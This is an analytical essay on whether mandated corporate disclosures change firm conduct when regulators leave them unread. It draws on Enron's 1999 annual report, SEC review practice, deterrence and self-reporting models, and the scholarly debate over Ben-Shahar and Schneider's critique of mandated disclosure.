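# Whether mandated disclosures discipline firms even when regulators never read them

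## What a filing is, who might read it, and what counts as discipline

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty on a firm to report specified information to the public, a regulator, or both. For example, publicly traded companies must publish their accounts, factories must list the chemicals they release, and lenders must state the cost of a loan. A filing is a document that a firm submits or publishes under such a duty. It is a public disclosure if anyone may read it, and a confidential disclosure if only named officials may read it and it is exempt from public-records requests.

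Agencies receive far more filings than their staff can read, and scholars disagree about what the unread ones are worth. Some argue that unread filings still restrain firms, because managers know the document will be on file if something goes wrong, people outside the agency may read it, and compiling it may teach managers something about their own business. A formal model can make part of this argument precise. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue instead that mandated disclosure fails because the people it is meant to help mostly ignore it or cannot use it. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, because some companies that train the most capable AI models send confidential reports to state officials under laws such as California's SB 53.

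### Enron's annual report for 1999

On 30 March 2000 Enron, an energy company in Houston, filed its annual report for 1999 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees American securities markets. The report was a Form 10-K, which companies with publicly traded shares must file each year to describe their business and finances. Enron also had to disclose its dealings with "related parties", such as its executives and the entities they controlled, and it did so in note 16 to the financial statements. According to *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs staff report on the company's collapse, Enron named two partnerships in that note, LJM and LJM2, and said that "a senior officer of Enron" controlled them. The officer was Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, but readers had to look in a separate filing,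 the proxy statement for shareholders, to find his name.

Enron's corporate accountants wrote the first drafts of such notes and sent them to securities lawyers, the investor-relations staff, an outside law firm and the auditor, Arthur Andersen. They revised and recirculated the text until no open points remained. The chief accounting officer settled disagreements and signed the finished report, as did Fastow and every director. For the related-party notes, though, the accountants largely deferred to the unit that had put the partnership deals together, because its people knew the details. Enron had no systematic procedure for finding every deal that belonged in the note.

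Once the report was filed, anyone could read it on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. Nobody at the SEC reviewed it or the reports for 1998 and 2000. The agency aimed to review each company's 10-K once every three years. It had finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999, so the next review was due in 2002, but Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

Other people did read it. An outside reader is anyone beyond the firm and the receiving agency who reads a filing, such as a journalist, analyst, researcher, campaigner, rival or claimant's lawyer. James Chanos ran an investment firm that profits when overpriced shares fall. He told the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2002 that the 1999 10-K was the first Enron document his firm analysed, after a newspaper article about energy traders' accounting caught his interest. His team worked out that Enron earned about seven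 cents before tax on each dollar of capital, while the capital probably cost closer to nine. They read the notes on related-party deals repeatedly but could not tell how the deals affected Enron's finances. They began to bet against the shares in November 2000.

Chanos was unusual. The Senate staff found one large institutional investor that had kept Enron out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998 because Enron had so many off-balance-sheet entities. They also found that all fifteen analysts covering Enron at major Wall Street firms still rated it a "buy" when the scandal broke. At the hearing where Chanos testified, Representative Joe Barton, who had taken six accounting courses, said he had spent an hour on Enron's annual report and could not understand it.

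None of this reading visibly restrained Enron. William Powers, who led the inquiry by the company's own board, told another U.S. House hearing that Enron had inflated its earnings by more than $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001, and that over 70 percent of the earnings it reported for that period were not real. All of this overstatement came after the 1999 report was public, and most of it came after Chanos had placed his bet.

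### Conduct, reporting and timing

Discipline here means a change in a firm's conduct, not only in its reporting, caused by the duty to disclose. Much of what happens around filings does not meet this definition. When SEC staff read Enron's annual report for 1991 in full, they sent three comment letters and Enron amended the report. In 1999 the agency opened an informal inquiry into an Enron wind-power affiliate's disclosures about the year-2000 computer problem, and closed it after the company revised them. Investors may have been better informed as a result in both cases, but there is no sign that Enron changed how it ran its business.

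A firm can also respond to a disclosure rule by working on the wording of its filing. SEC rules required Enron to state the amount of an executive's interest in a related-party deal "where practicable". Fastow did not want his gains from the partnerships to appear. Enron's lawyers reasoned that a final figure was not practicable because most of the deals were still open, and the company left it out. The Powers report later put what Fastow had received at $30 million or more. The disclosure rule may still have disciplined Fastow. An in-house lawyer warned him that the figure would very probably have to go into the 2002 proxy statement, and in the third quarter of 2001 he sold his interest in LJM2. If the warning prompted the sale, the prospect of disclosure changed his conduct before the filing was written, though it is unclear by how much.

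Suppose a factory must report its emissions of a chemical, and the reported total falls by a fifth. The factory may be releasing less, or its engineers may have switched to an estimation method that yields a smaller number. A researcher who has only the filings cannot tell which happened without another record, such as air samples or purchases of the chemical.

Disclosure can discipline a firm before or after it acts. It deters when a manager drops a plan because the firm would have to report it, and it corrects when someone reads the report and the firm stops or someone makes it stop. In Enron's case, the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs thought correction would have come too late by 2001, since a review of the 2000 report at the SEC's normal pace could have done little more than hasten the collapse. But the staff suggested that Enron and its auditor might have avoided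 the worst practices if they had expected the SEC to insist on clear disclosure, because they would have been reluctant to reveal the details.

That counterfactual argument is untested. It depends on Enron expecting someone at the SEC to read closely, so it lends little support to the idea that an unread filing disciplines a firm by itself. The staff also conceded that Enron had hidden much of the fraud where a reader of the filing could not have detected it.

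### Four channels

A filing can affect conduct through four channels, which differ in whether and when someone has to read it.

- Later liability means legal penalties or damages after a harm or a leak, with the filing or its absence as evidence, so a reader is necessary only once something has gone wrong.
- Enforcement means that the agency uses the filing to open an investigation, demand a correction or choose whom to inspect, either when the filing arrives or, if officials left it unread, after some event has sent them back to it.
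- Outside readers act on what they find by selling shares, publishing a story, organising a campaign or bringing a claim, and to change the firm's course they have to read at about the time of filing.
- Effects inside the firm follow because staff must measure, write down and sign off what the firm reports, and these need no reader outside the firm at all.

Confidentiality rules out outside readers unless somebody leaks the document, but the other three remain possible. None of them works automatically. At Enron, lawyers, accountants, an auditor and the whole board took part in the sign-off, but the people who had made the deals largely supplied the description of them, which is a poor arrangement if writing things down is meant to expose problems. The SEC and federal prosecutors did bring charges against Fastow in October 2002, ten months after the bankruptcy, but liability could have restrained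 him only if he had foreseen it and taken it seriously while he was still doing the deals.

### Three situations in which filings go unread

The claim that regulators "never read" filings can mean different things. In some cases the regulator reads nothing. Under a requirement created in 1975, large investment managers must report their shareholdings to the SEC every quarter on Form 13F, which is public. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the SEC's inspector general found in 2010 that no office at the agency "conducts any regular or systematic review" of the forms and that none considered reading them its job, although Congress had expected the agency to use them extensively. Errors stayed in the database until someone outside the agency noticed them. At the height of the filing season, one SEC paralegal took about two dozen calls a week from graduate students, academics, investors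 and bankers who had spotted mistakes.

Those callers were part of a large readership. When the SEC proposed in 2020 to exempt 89 percent of the managers from filing, it received 2,238 letters against the plan and 24 in favour, according to a Goldman Sachs count cited in IR Magazine's *SEC set to ‘shelve’ 13F proposal, according to Bloomberg report* (2020). The letters are good evidence that outsiders value the form, but they do not show whether fund managers invest differently because they must file it.

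The SEC reviews only a sample of the 10-Ks it receives. In fiscal 2001, its staff completed a full or financial-statement review of 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, about 16 percent, and roughly 9,200 companies had gone three years without one. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which turned the goal of reviewing each company at least once every three years into a legal requirement. Coverage is now much higher. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025) reports 6,695 annual-report reviews over fiscal 2023 and 2024, for a little more than 7,400 companies. That is about 45 reviews a year for every hundred companies. Just under 300 staff did the reviews, and their number has since fallen by around a tenth.

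But reviews are limited. SEC accountants check at least the financial statements and related disclosures, and they or the agency's lawyers review the whole document in only a few cases. Two of the nine industry offices, including the one for energy and transportation, completed no full review of an annual report in those two years. Reviewers also do not re-audit the numbers, and SEC staff told the Senate investigators that a company that simply lied about its revenue might well get through. A firm can be certain of some review within three years, but it does not know when the review will happen or how close it will be, because the agency keeps its selection criteria secret, as the SEC's *Filing Review Process* explains.

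In the remaining situation, regulators search the files after an event. In August 2001, after press reports about Enron's accounting and the sudden resignation of its chief executive, the SEC's Fort Worth office opened an informal inquiry. Its staff then looked for the first time at the 2000 10-K, which was more than four months old. Regulators can therefore sample the same form in ordinary years and search it when a problem emerges.

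A manager tempted to misreport faces a different risk in each case. If officials sample filings, they may discover the misreporting even if nothing else goes wrong. If they search filings only after an event, the chance that they discover it is no greater than the chance of the event. If they never look, the manager has only outside readers, the courts and colleagues to worry about. Making the filing confidential removes the outside readers, who can't point out mistakes in a document they can't see. Hedge-fund advisers, for instance, report to the SEC on Form PF, which the agencies collect in confidence and use for examinations and investigations, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026).

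### Natural experiments

Firms that disclose a lot differ from firms that disclose little in size, industry, age and much else, so simply comparing the two groups reveals almost nothing about the effects of disclosure. Researchers instead look for natural experiments, in which a rule change affects some firms but not others. They measure how much each group's conduct changed after the rule change and take the difference between the two changes as the rule's effect.

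A proposed change to Form PF could show the effect of ending a filing duty. In April 2026 the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, proposed to raise the filing threshold from $150 million in private-fund assets to $1 billion. If they adopt the change, an adviser with $600 million will stop filing and one with $1.5 billion will keep filing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the smaller advisers' funds borrowed 40 cents per dollar of investors' money before the change and 52 cents after it, while the larger advisers' funds went from 50 to 55. The 5-cent rise in the larger advisers' funds stands for whatever was happening to everyone, such as cheaper credit, so the estimated effect of ending the duty is (52 − 40) − (55 − 50) = 7 cents.

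The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule change. Researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier years. Even if they did, small funds may respond more strongly than large ones to cheap credit, another rule may take effect in the same month, or advisers just above the line may shrink to get under it. Studies of disclosure also have trouble getting data. The released advisers would no longer report their borrowing, so researchers would have to get the figures elsewhere, perhaps from lenders. When a duty is new, there may be no record of what firms did before it.

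A sound natural experiment measures the overall effect of a disclosure duty. If a new public filing makes firms behave better, the cause could be fear of lawsuits, attention from journalists, or managers seeing a number for the first time. To separate these causes, researchers need a rule change that affected only one of them.

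## Theory: how a filing the regulator never reads could change conduct

Economic models can show what each of the four channels needs in order to work, and the simplest comes from the economics of deterrence. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than using the same time and resources elsewhere. An offender who gains Y from the offence and faces a probability p of conviction and a penalty f has expected utility pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who is risk-neutral, and so minds an even chance of losing 100 as much as a certain loss of 50, this reduces to Y − pf. A risk-neutral firm therefore refrains when the expected penalty, pf, exceeds its gain from the offence, Y.

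A filing the regulator never reads can still deter misconduct if the manager knows it raises the chance that someone eventually catches the firm, or the penalty when they do.

### Adding readers

Suppose a firm must file a document that would reveal its misconduct to an attentive reader, and the regulator never opens it. There are n outside readers, and each has a chance r of noticing the problem. There is also a chance q that a later investigation finds the filing and uses it. The firm escapes only if all of them miss it. If the chances are independent, the probability of escape is (1 − q)(1 − r)^n, so

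exposure = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)^n.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the sanction needed to deter the firm depends on n. The firm gains 10 from the misconduct, and each reader has a 1 percent chance of noticing it. The misconduct has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm that officials investigate, and they then have an 80 percent chance of using the filing, so q is 8 percent. The sanction needed is the gain divided by the exposure.

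| Independent outside readers | Exposure | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 88% | about 11 |
| 20 | about 25% | about 40 |
| 0 | 8% | 125 |

Each of these readers misses the problem 99 times in 100, but 200 of them together make exposure very likely. With no readers, the filing still has some effect on conduct, but the sanction has to be more than ten times as large.

The expected penalty is 10 in every row, so only a firm indifferent to risk would treat the rows alike. Becker showed that people who like risk are deterred more by a rise in the probability of conviction than by an equal percentage rise in the penalty, and that the opposite holds for people who dislike risk. The early studies he cited, on seven felonies, generally found that probability had the larger effect. If managers resemble those offenders, an 8 percent chance of losing 125 will restrain them less than an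 88 percent chance of losing 11. But the felonies were crimes like burglary and car theft, so the studies are weak evidence about managers.

### Weak points in the arithmetic

Readers copy one another. If the 200 readers are really ten groups, each following a single analyst or newspaper, n is 10, the chance of exposure drops to about 17 percent, and deterring the firm takes a sanction of about 60. Enron's fifteen Wall Street analysts, for example, were not fifteen independent checks. Copying does help once someone spots the problem, because the others spread the news and increase the damage to the firm.

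The firm also writes the filing, so it can choose vague wording. If that cuts each reader's chance of noticing from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, 200 readers are about as likely to notice as 20 were before. Vague wording can also make the filing weaker evidence. If the chance that investigators can use it falls from 80 to 20 percent, q falls to 2 percent, and the sanction needed to deter a firm with no outside readers rises from 125 to 500.

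Sanctions are limited because a firm can't pay more than it owns and some statutes, including California's SB 53, cap the penalty. If the most the firm can lose is 50, the chance of exposure has to reach 20 percent to deter it, which takes 14 independent readers. No permitted sanction is large enough if nobody reads the filing.

Investigators might have proved their case from emails and witnesses without the filing. If they would have managed this half the time, the chance of exposure was already 5 percent, and the filing adds only three percentage points. A reader who notices something must also act in a way that hurts the firm. James Chanos only bet against Enron's shares, which is very different from fining the company, yet the formula treats a falling share price, a newspaper story and a court judgment as the same sanction. The formula also covers only disclosure that presses firms to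 behave better, which the legal scholar Richard Craswell calls dynamic disclosure, and not disclosure that helps customers choose among existing products.

### Reporting one's own violations

The formula also assumes that the filing contains evidence of any violation, but a firm that has broken the law would usually rather leave that out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when violators will report themselves. In their basic model, an authority examines people at random, and an examination always reveals whether someone has committed a harmful act. Anyone who reports the act before being examined pays a smaller penalty and avoids examination. Violators report if the penalty for reporting is no larger than the chance of detection times the full penalty. If the chance is 20 percent and the full penalty is 100, they will report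 when the penalty for reporting is 20 or less.

If the chance of detection is zero, firms will report only if reporting costs them nothing. A legal duty to report does not change this. American law, for example, punishes firms for failing to report releases of hazardous substances, separately from any penalty for the release. The extra penalty raises the cost of getting caught, but a firm still multiplies that cost by the chance of getting caught, so if a release could not be detected without the firm's report, no penalty for silence is high enough to make the firm report it.

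In the model, the best policy therefore always includes some examinations. When acts differ in how harmful they are, the authority should most often examine people who report nothing, rather than open only the alarming filings. It need not examine those who admit to the worst acts and pay the highest penalty.

Self-reporting does not deter anyone by itself in this model. If the authority sets the penalty for reporting equal to the expected penalty for silence, exactly the same people commit the act as before. The authority benefits by saving the cost of examining those who report, but only if someone reads the reports.

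An unread filing also changes the firm's choice, because an honest report brings no immediate penalty but stays on file as possible evidence. The firm has to compare what it would pay after a harm if it had reported the problem with what it would pay if it had concealed it. Honesty is the better choice only if the law treats concealment more harshly and investigators could discover the concealment without the firm's help. In the invented example, once there are no outside readers, the only chance of independent detection is the 10 percent chance that a harm occurs and is investigated.

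Kaplow and Shavell gave several reasons why violators often don't report themselves. The discount for reporting may be too small, or the violator may underestimate the risk, or may know that detection is unlikely in its own case. It may also not know that it has broken a rule, as when a firm doesn't realise that a chemical it uses is listed as toxic. A duty to measure could help with that last problem.

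### Measuring for the manager and measuring for the market

Accounting theorists have argued that measurement rules change business decisions. Kanodia and Sapra (2016), in *A Real Effects Perspective to Accounting Measurement and Disclosure*, call this the real effects hypothesis and reject the view that accounting only records what would have happened anyway. Their argument depends on an outside audience, so it doesn't support the idea that an unread filing disciplines a firm because staff have to compile it. They note that information can change the decisions of the person who receives it, since a farmer who learns how much rain to expect may plant rice instead of wheat, but they set such cases aside. They assume that managers already have the information and ask how disclosing it to outsiders changes what managers do.

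The mechanism works through the share price. Investors can see cash leaving a firm, but they can't tell how much of it is investment and how much is running costs. They estimate the split from the accounts, and the price reflects their estimate. A manager who cares about the price will choose investments partly for how they will look in the accounts. If the accounts measure investment badly, spending that would pay off in ten years can look like high costs today, which gives the manager a reason to cut it. More accurate measurement is likely to improve investment, according to Chicago Booth's research summary *The Observer Effect in Accounting*. According to teaching notes from Duke University (2025), such distortions arise when the manager and investors have different aims and the manager knows something that he or she can't credibly communicate. Researchers usually model the difference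 in aims by assuming that the manager has to sell part of the firm before the results are clear.

Disclosure to investors can also make conduct worse. Edmans, Heinle and Huang, in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, modelled a manager who can disclose "hard" information but not "soft" information. More disclosure leads the manager to improve the hard information at the expense of the soft, for instance by cutting investment. *Short Changing Compliance* describes a related problem with spending on legal compliance. Firms with a high risk of misconduct benefit most from this spending, so investors can take a large budget as a sign of that risk, and managers paid in shares prefer not to disclose it.

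The farmer is a better model for effects inside the firm. A factory manager who has to add up chemical releases might discover a leaking valve that is wasting expensive solvent, and would fix it whether or not anyone read the filing. But this requires that the manager did not already know about the leak and gains by fixing it. If measuring pays for itself, the firm may not have done it already because it was too busy, didn't know there was anything to find, or was safer not knowing.

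### When it is safer not to look

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explained how liability can discourage a company from investigating its own employees. In their example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities detect each violation with probability 1/5. If the company monitors, only three break the law, but the evidence this produces raises the probability of detection to 1/2. The company pays a fine F for each violation detected. Without monitoring, it expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F. With monitoring, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring is therefore more expensive for the company, and raising the fine increases the difference.

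Monitoring deters some violations, but it also helps the authorities prove the rest. Arlen and Kraakman call this second effect the liability enhancement effect. Their example is Princeton Newport, a securities firm. The government used the firm's trading records to work out that an employee might have traded illegally, and later obtained evidence against the firm from its documents and taped telephone calls.

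Two of the channels by which an unread filing might change conduct, the threat of later liability and what the firm learns by preparing the filing, conflict with each other. The better the filing is as evidence, the stronger the threat of liability, but also the more reason the firm has to avoid learning anything it would have to write down.

Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to make the company liable for failing to monitor. Suppose, in the same example, that a company that monitors properly owes nothing for its employees' violations, and that the fine for each violation at other companies, F, is twice the cost of monitoring. A company that does not monitor then expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or twice the cost of monitoring, while one that monitors pays only for the monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman preferred a mixture, in which penalties are high but are reduced, though not to zero, for companies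 that monitor and report. A disclosure law can work in a similar way if it punishes careless measurement, whatever the measurements reveal. Courts would have to tell serious measurement from a token effort, though Arlen and Kraakman thought that even a poorly specified duty would produce some monitoring.

Another approach is to keep the company's findings out of court. By the end of 1996 at least 18 American states had given some form of legal privilege to companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman thought these laws did not create proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

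Most of this analysis treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the manager who decides not to look may retire or change jobs before anyone discovers the violation. Arlen (2023), in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, argues that such conflicts of interest, along with weak enforcement, still undermine corporate criminal liability, and that directors should have stronger duties to acquire information.

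### Crying wolf

Fear of penalties can also produce too many reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled banks that must tell the government about customers' transfers that might be money laundering. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transfer that turns out to be laundering, but nothing for a false alarm. It can only choose whether to report, and cannot convey exactly how suspicious it finds the transfer.

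Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of a bank's 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank judges 80 percent of each kind correctly. It will suspect 80 guilty transfers and 180 innocent ones. If it reports those 260, about 31 percent of its reports concern real laundering, compared with under 3 percent of the unreported transfers, so investigators know where to concentrate. Suppose also that each report costs the bank $100 and that investigators would discover the truth about 5 percent of unreported transfers. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, the bank will report the suspicious transfers once the fine exceeds $6,500. Once the fine exceeds $74,000, it will also report the innocent-looking ones, because leaving one unreported carries a 1 in 740 chance of a fine. A report then gives investigators no new information about whether a transfer is laundering, because they already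 knew that one in ten was.

In the model, prosecutions rise with the fine at first, then fall back to where they would be with no fines. Takáts suggested lower fines, or a fee for each report. This departs from Becker's case for severe penalties because the bank is not the criminal, and a severe penalty distorts what the bank tells the government. Takáts thought that American figures up to 2004 fitted the model, since reports kept rising while prosecutions fell after 1999. However, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

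A firm reporting on itself has more to hide than Takáts's bank, but it can protect itself in a similar way, by mentioning every conceivable risk. Takáts cited a finding that the average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000, though some of that growth may reflect new requirements. Clutter hinders an analyst who doesn't know what to look for far more than an investigator who arrives after an explosion already knowing the date and the plant, so it should reduce r more than q in the exposure formula. The firm may still benefit in court, because it can point to a sentence on page 90 and argue that it disclosed the danger.

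### Predictions for a filing that becomes confidential

Suppose a legislature keeps a filing duty but makes the filings confidential, and no official reads them. The theories lead to different predictions.

| Theory | Conduct | Content of the filings |
|---|---|---|
| Becker's condition with outside readers | Worse, especially where many independent outsiders used to read | Less need for vague wording |
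| Kaplow and Shavell | Worse only if outsiders used to detect violations | More or less honest, depending on which cost falls further |
| Kanodia and Sapra | Loses both the good and the bad effects of investors' attention | Less attention to how figures look to investors |
| Information for the manager | Unchanged, because staff still have to measure | Unchanged |
| Arlen and Kraakman | Better if courts can no longer use the filing, because firms can safely look for violations | More violations found and recorded |
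| Takáts | No direct prediction | Less padding if firms feared outsiders' lawsuits, unchanged if they feared official fines |

In the first row, where the sanction is 40, the firm in the invented example expects to lose about 35 if 200 outsiders read its filing, far more than the 10 it would gain. Once the filing is confidential, the firm expects to lose only 3.2, so it goes ahead. But if hardly anyone read the filing when it was public, making it confidential should change little.

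Kaplow and Shavell's condition shows why confidentiality might make firms more honest. A firm loses less by reporting honestly if no newspaper can print the report, but lying also becomes safer because no outsider can check it. Firms will become more candid only if confidentiality reduces the loss from honesty by more than it reduces the expected loss from lying, so it should work best where inspectors can discover violations on their own.

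If firms report more violations after the filings become confidential, they may be breaking the law more often, looking harder for violations or admitting more of what they find. The best test would therefore use a rule change that affects who can read the filings but not the duty to compile them, along with a record of conduct separate from the filings.

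## Studies of readers and the case that mandated disclosure fails

When regulators don't read a filing, how much it restrains a firm depends heavily on how many outsiders do. The disclosures that consumers receive often have almost no readers, and the general case against disclosure rules rests largely on that fact. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) surveyed research on loans, medical consent, contracts, police warnings and many other subjects. They concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails to improve people's decisions and that the failure is inherent in the method. They argued that it works only if lawmakers, disclosing firms and recipients all do their parts well, and that this rarely happens. They expanded the argument in a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*.

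### Lawmakers, firms and recipients

In this account, lawmakers require too much disclosure. A shocking case creates pressure to act, and a disclosure rule is attractive because it costs the government almost nothing and leaves prices and products alone. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state the cost of credit, by 92 votes to none. Rules then grow because after each new scandal people think of something else that firms should have disclosed, and nobody campaigns as hard to remove a requirement as to add one.

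Legislators also consider each rule separately, while the public has to cope with all of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem and illustrate it with an imaginary Chris Consumer, who spends his day reading every disclosure he meets, from the sticker on his toaster's cord to a pharmacy's 2,023-word privacy notice. Their evidence on lawmakers is weaker than the rest, because the several hundred disclosure statutes they found in California, Michigan and Illinois show that such laws are common but not that there are too many.

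Firms then struggle to comply or try to avoid complying. The Federal Reserve's truth-in-lending regulation became so complicated that, according to one legal scholar, the Fed's pamphlets for helping lenders comply with it did not meet its requirements. European law required drug packages to carry a leaflet on side effects, but 40 percent of the leaflets in one study did not indicate how likely any side effect was. When American health plans had to disclose how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might make care worse.

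The example closest to a company filing is the Clery Act, which requires roughly 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics every year. Staff must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, and an expert who audits these figures had never found a fully compliant campus. Colleges report totals rather than rates, so a large, safe campus can look worse than a small, dangerous one. A college that polices more and encourages students to report crimes will also have more crimes to publish, much as Arlen and Kraakman's company produced evidence against itself by monitoring its employees. When colleges still had to print the reports, one visitor to the freshman dormitories on delivery day found bins full of them.

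Most of the evidence concerns the recipients, who often don't read what they receive. The software site PC Pitstop promised $1,000 in its licence agreement to any user who responded, and someone did only after four months and 3,000 downloads. People who do pay attention may not understand. American police must warn suspects of their rights, but in one study fewer than 7 percent of detainees who had just heard an easily worded warning accurately recalled that a court-appointed lawyer is free.

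Many people would also rather leave the decision to someone else. Patients in another study rated their wish for information at 80 out of 100 on average, and their wish to make their own medical decisions at 33.

### One or two shoppers in a thousand

The best measurement of consumers' reading comes from online software shops. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who did read no more than a small part. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, using an earlier version of the study, noted that the median reader spent 29 seconds on the page, too little time to read 150 words, while the agreements averaged more than 2,000. Because comparing products online is so easy, Bakos and colleagues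 concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms rather than the effort of getting to them.

They were testing the informed-minority hypothesis, which holds that a few careful buyers in a competitive market protect everyone else, because sellers want their business and offer all buyers the same contract. One or two careful buyers in a thousand are too few to give a seller reason to improve its contract.

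Ben-Shahar and Schneider had other doubts about relying on expert readers. Firms can give careful readers a better deal than everyone else. Comcast, a cable company, let customers keep their right to sue only if they notified it within 30 days of receiving the agreement, and it put this offer in the small print. They also doubted that consumer watchdogs need mandated disclosures, since these groups can get information without them and often rely on feedback and their own product tests.

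*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how people respond when they find out that a seller deceived them about a contract. Clauses that they had not read when they signed still had a significant and harmful psychological effect on them. This is a reason for caution about the idea that unread documents restrain the firms that write them, because here the document worked in the seller's favour.

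### Replies to Ben-Shahar and Schneider

Richard Craswell, who had worked for the Federal Trade Commission, thought that many disclosure laws do fail, and in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) he agreed with roughly 85 percent of their argument. But he complained that they never defined success. As far as he could tell, they cited no study that found a disclosure's total costs exceeded its total benefits. Instead, they listed nine steps, by his count, where something can go wrong, and treated trouble at any one of them as failure of the whole.

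However, most of these steps can partly succeed. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of consumers manage each of their four steps (finding the information, understanding it, remembering it and drawing the right conclusion), and the steps are independent, about 13 percent will use the disclosure properly. Whether that is a success depends on what the information is worth and what it costs to provide. Thirteen percent would be an excellent result for a warning about a fatal side effect but a poor one for an expensive notice about something trivial.

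Craswell also argued that critics of mandated disclosure had often measured the wrong thing. Most of their evidence concerned static disclosure, which helps customers choose, rather than dynamic disclosure, which gives sellers a reason to improve their products. Let s be a product's true safety and r the safety that buyers perceive. Static disclosure succeeds fully when r = s, so that buyers judge the product's safety correctly. Dynamic disclosure requires ∂r/∂s = 1, so that any improvement in safety raises buyers' perception of it by the same amount.

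Surveys of what consumers understand cannot settle whether a disclosure disciplines firms, because a firm's incentive to improve depends on whether buyers notice changes. Suppose a car's true safety score is 60 and buyers believe it is 80. If the maker raises the score to 70 and buyers then believe it is 90, they are still wrong by 20 points, but the maker gets full credit for the improvement. If buyers instead knew the score was 60 but would not notice a rise to 70, they would be well informed and the maker would have no reason to improve.

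Cigarettes are Craswell's best example. Between 1950 and the mid-1960s, American smokers could learn from magazines or advertisements how much tar and nicotine each brand delivered, but only during some periods. Average levels typically declined while the information was available and stopped declining when it was not. Public attitudes to smoking moved steadily in one direction throughout, so they don't explain why the decline stopped and started. But most of the disclosures were voluntary, and average levels can fall when smokers switch brands, even if no manufacturer changes its product.

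The same doubt applies to his evidence on salad dressing. High-fat dressings lost market share faster once compulsory nutrition labels took effect in 1994. But this could have happened because shoppers chose differently among the same products, which by his own definition would be a static effect.

The legal scholar Ryan Bubb accepted that people rarely use disclosures to deliberate carefully, but thought that some disclosures work in another way. In *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) cites a study in which posting calorie counts at Starbucks reduced the calories in an average transaction by 6 percent, although customers' knowledge of calories did not measurably improve. The numbers may simply have drawn their attention to calories. A manager who has to look at the same unwelcome figure every year before signing a filing could be affected in a similar way, though the Starbucks study is not evidence of this.

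Bubb objected to a general presumption against disclosure and wanted to test each rule by its costs and benefits, which he expected would lead to the repeal of many existing rules. He also thought the optimists overstated their case. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil judged six of the eight disclosure systems they studied most closely to be moderately or highly effective, but Bubb doubted that three-quarters of all such rules work.

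*Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a Regulatory Review series of essays on the book, included several critics. The most relevant objection here came from the economist Ginger Zhe Jin, who argued that disclosure can change firms even if consumers ignore it. A firm that has to report a problem can no longer claim not to know about it. When American carmakers had to disclose how easily their SUVs rolled over, they measured the risk, improved the measurements and adopted industry standards to reduce it.

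Jin also pointed to kidney dialysis centres. After Medicare, the federal health programme, published ratings of them, fewer patients died at those with poor ratings, although the ratings did not affect how many patients each centre had. This suggests that the ratings led poorly rated centres to improve, but centres with unusually bad results in one period tend to do better in the next anyway. She also cited research on water suppliers and factories' toxic releases, and argued that firms would not bother to manipulate a disclosure that had no effect on their business.

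Ben-Shahar and Schneider's own survey describes a disclosure that changed conduct for the worse, even though almost no patients used it. In one study, fewer than 1 percent of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. Another study found that when states published such ratings, hospitals and doctors became reluctant to treat severely ill patients, who might lower their ratings.

Another critic, writing in The Regulatory Review, objected that much of the fine print the book ridicules, such as the terms for Apple's iTunes, is legal protection written by companies' own lawyers rather than anything the government requires. For the same reason, the software study is limited evidence about mandated disclosure. In an essay whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Radin Essay on Ben-Shahar’s & Schneider’s Book on Disclosure*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin noted that many disclosure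 rules exist because firms took advantage of customers who did not read, and asked whether those customers would be on their own if the rules disappeared.

*Response to Disclosurites*, the two authors' reply in The Regulatory Review, says they had never argued that all disclosure always fails, only that the successes were few and modest beside the failures. It also says their book's target was the duty of one party to a transaction to inform the other. The book did not cover income reported to the tax authorities, emissions reported to the Environmental Protection Agency, or banks' reports to the Federal Reserve about their capital. In those cases, they wrote, the government demands information so that it can enforce direct rules.

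### From consumers to filings

That reply excludes many regulatory filings from the argument, but it assumes that the government uses what it receives. A report that no official opens doesn't help enforce direct rules, at least until something goes wrong. Some filings also serve both officials and the public. Enron's annual report went to an agency but was also meant to inform people buying shares, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider count investor protection among the areas where disclosure has failed. Their premises are therefore worth examining one at a time.

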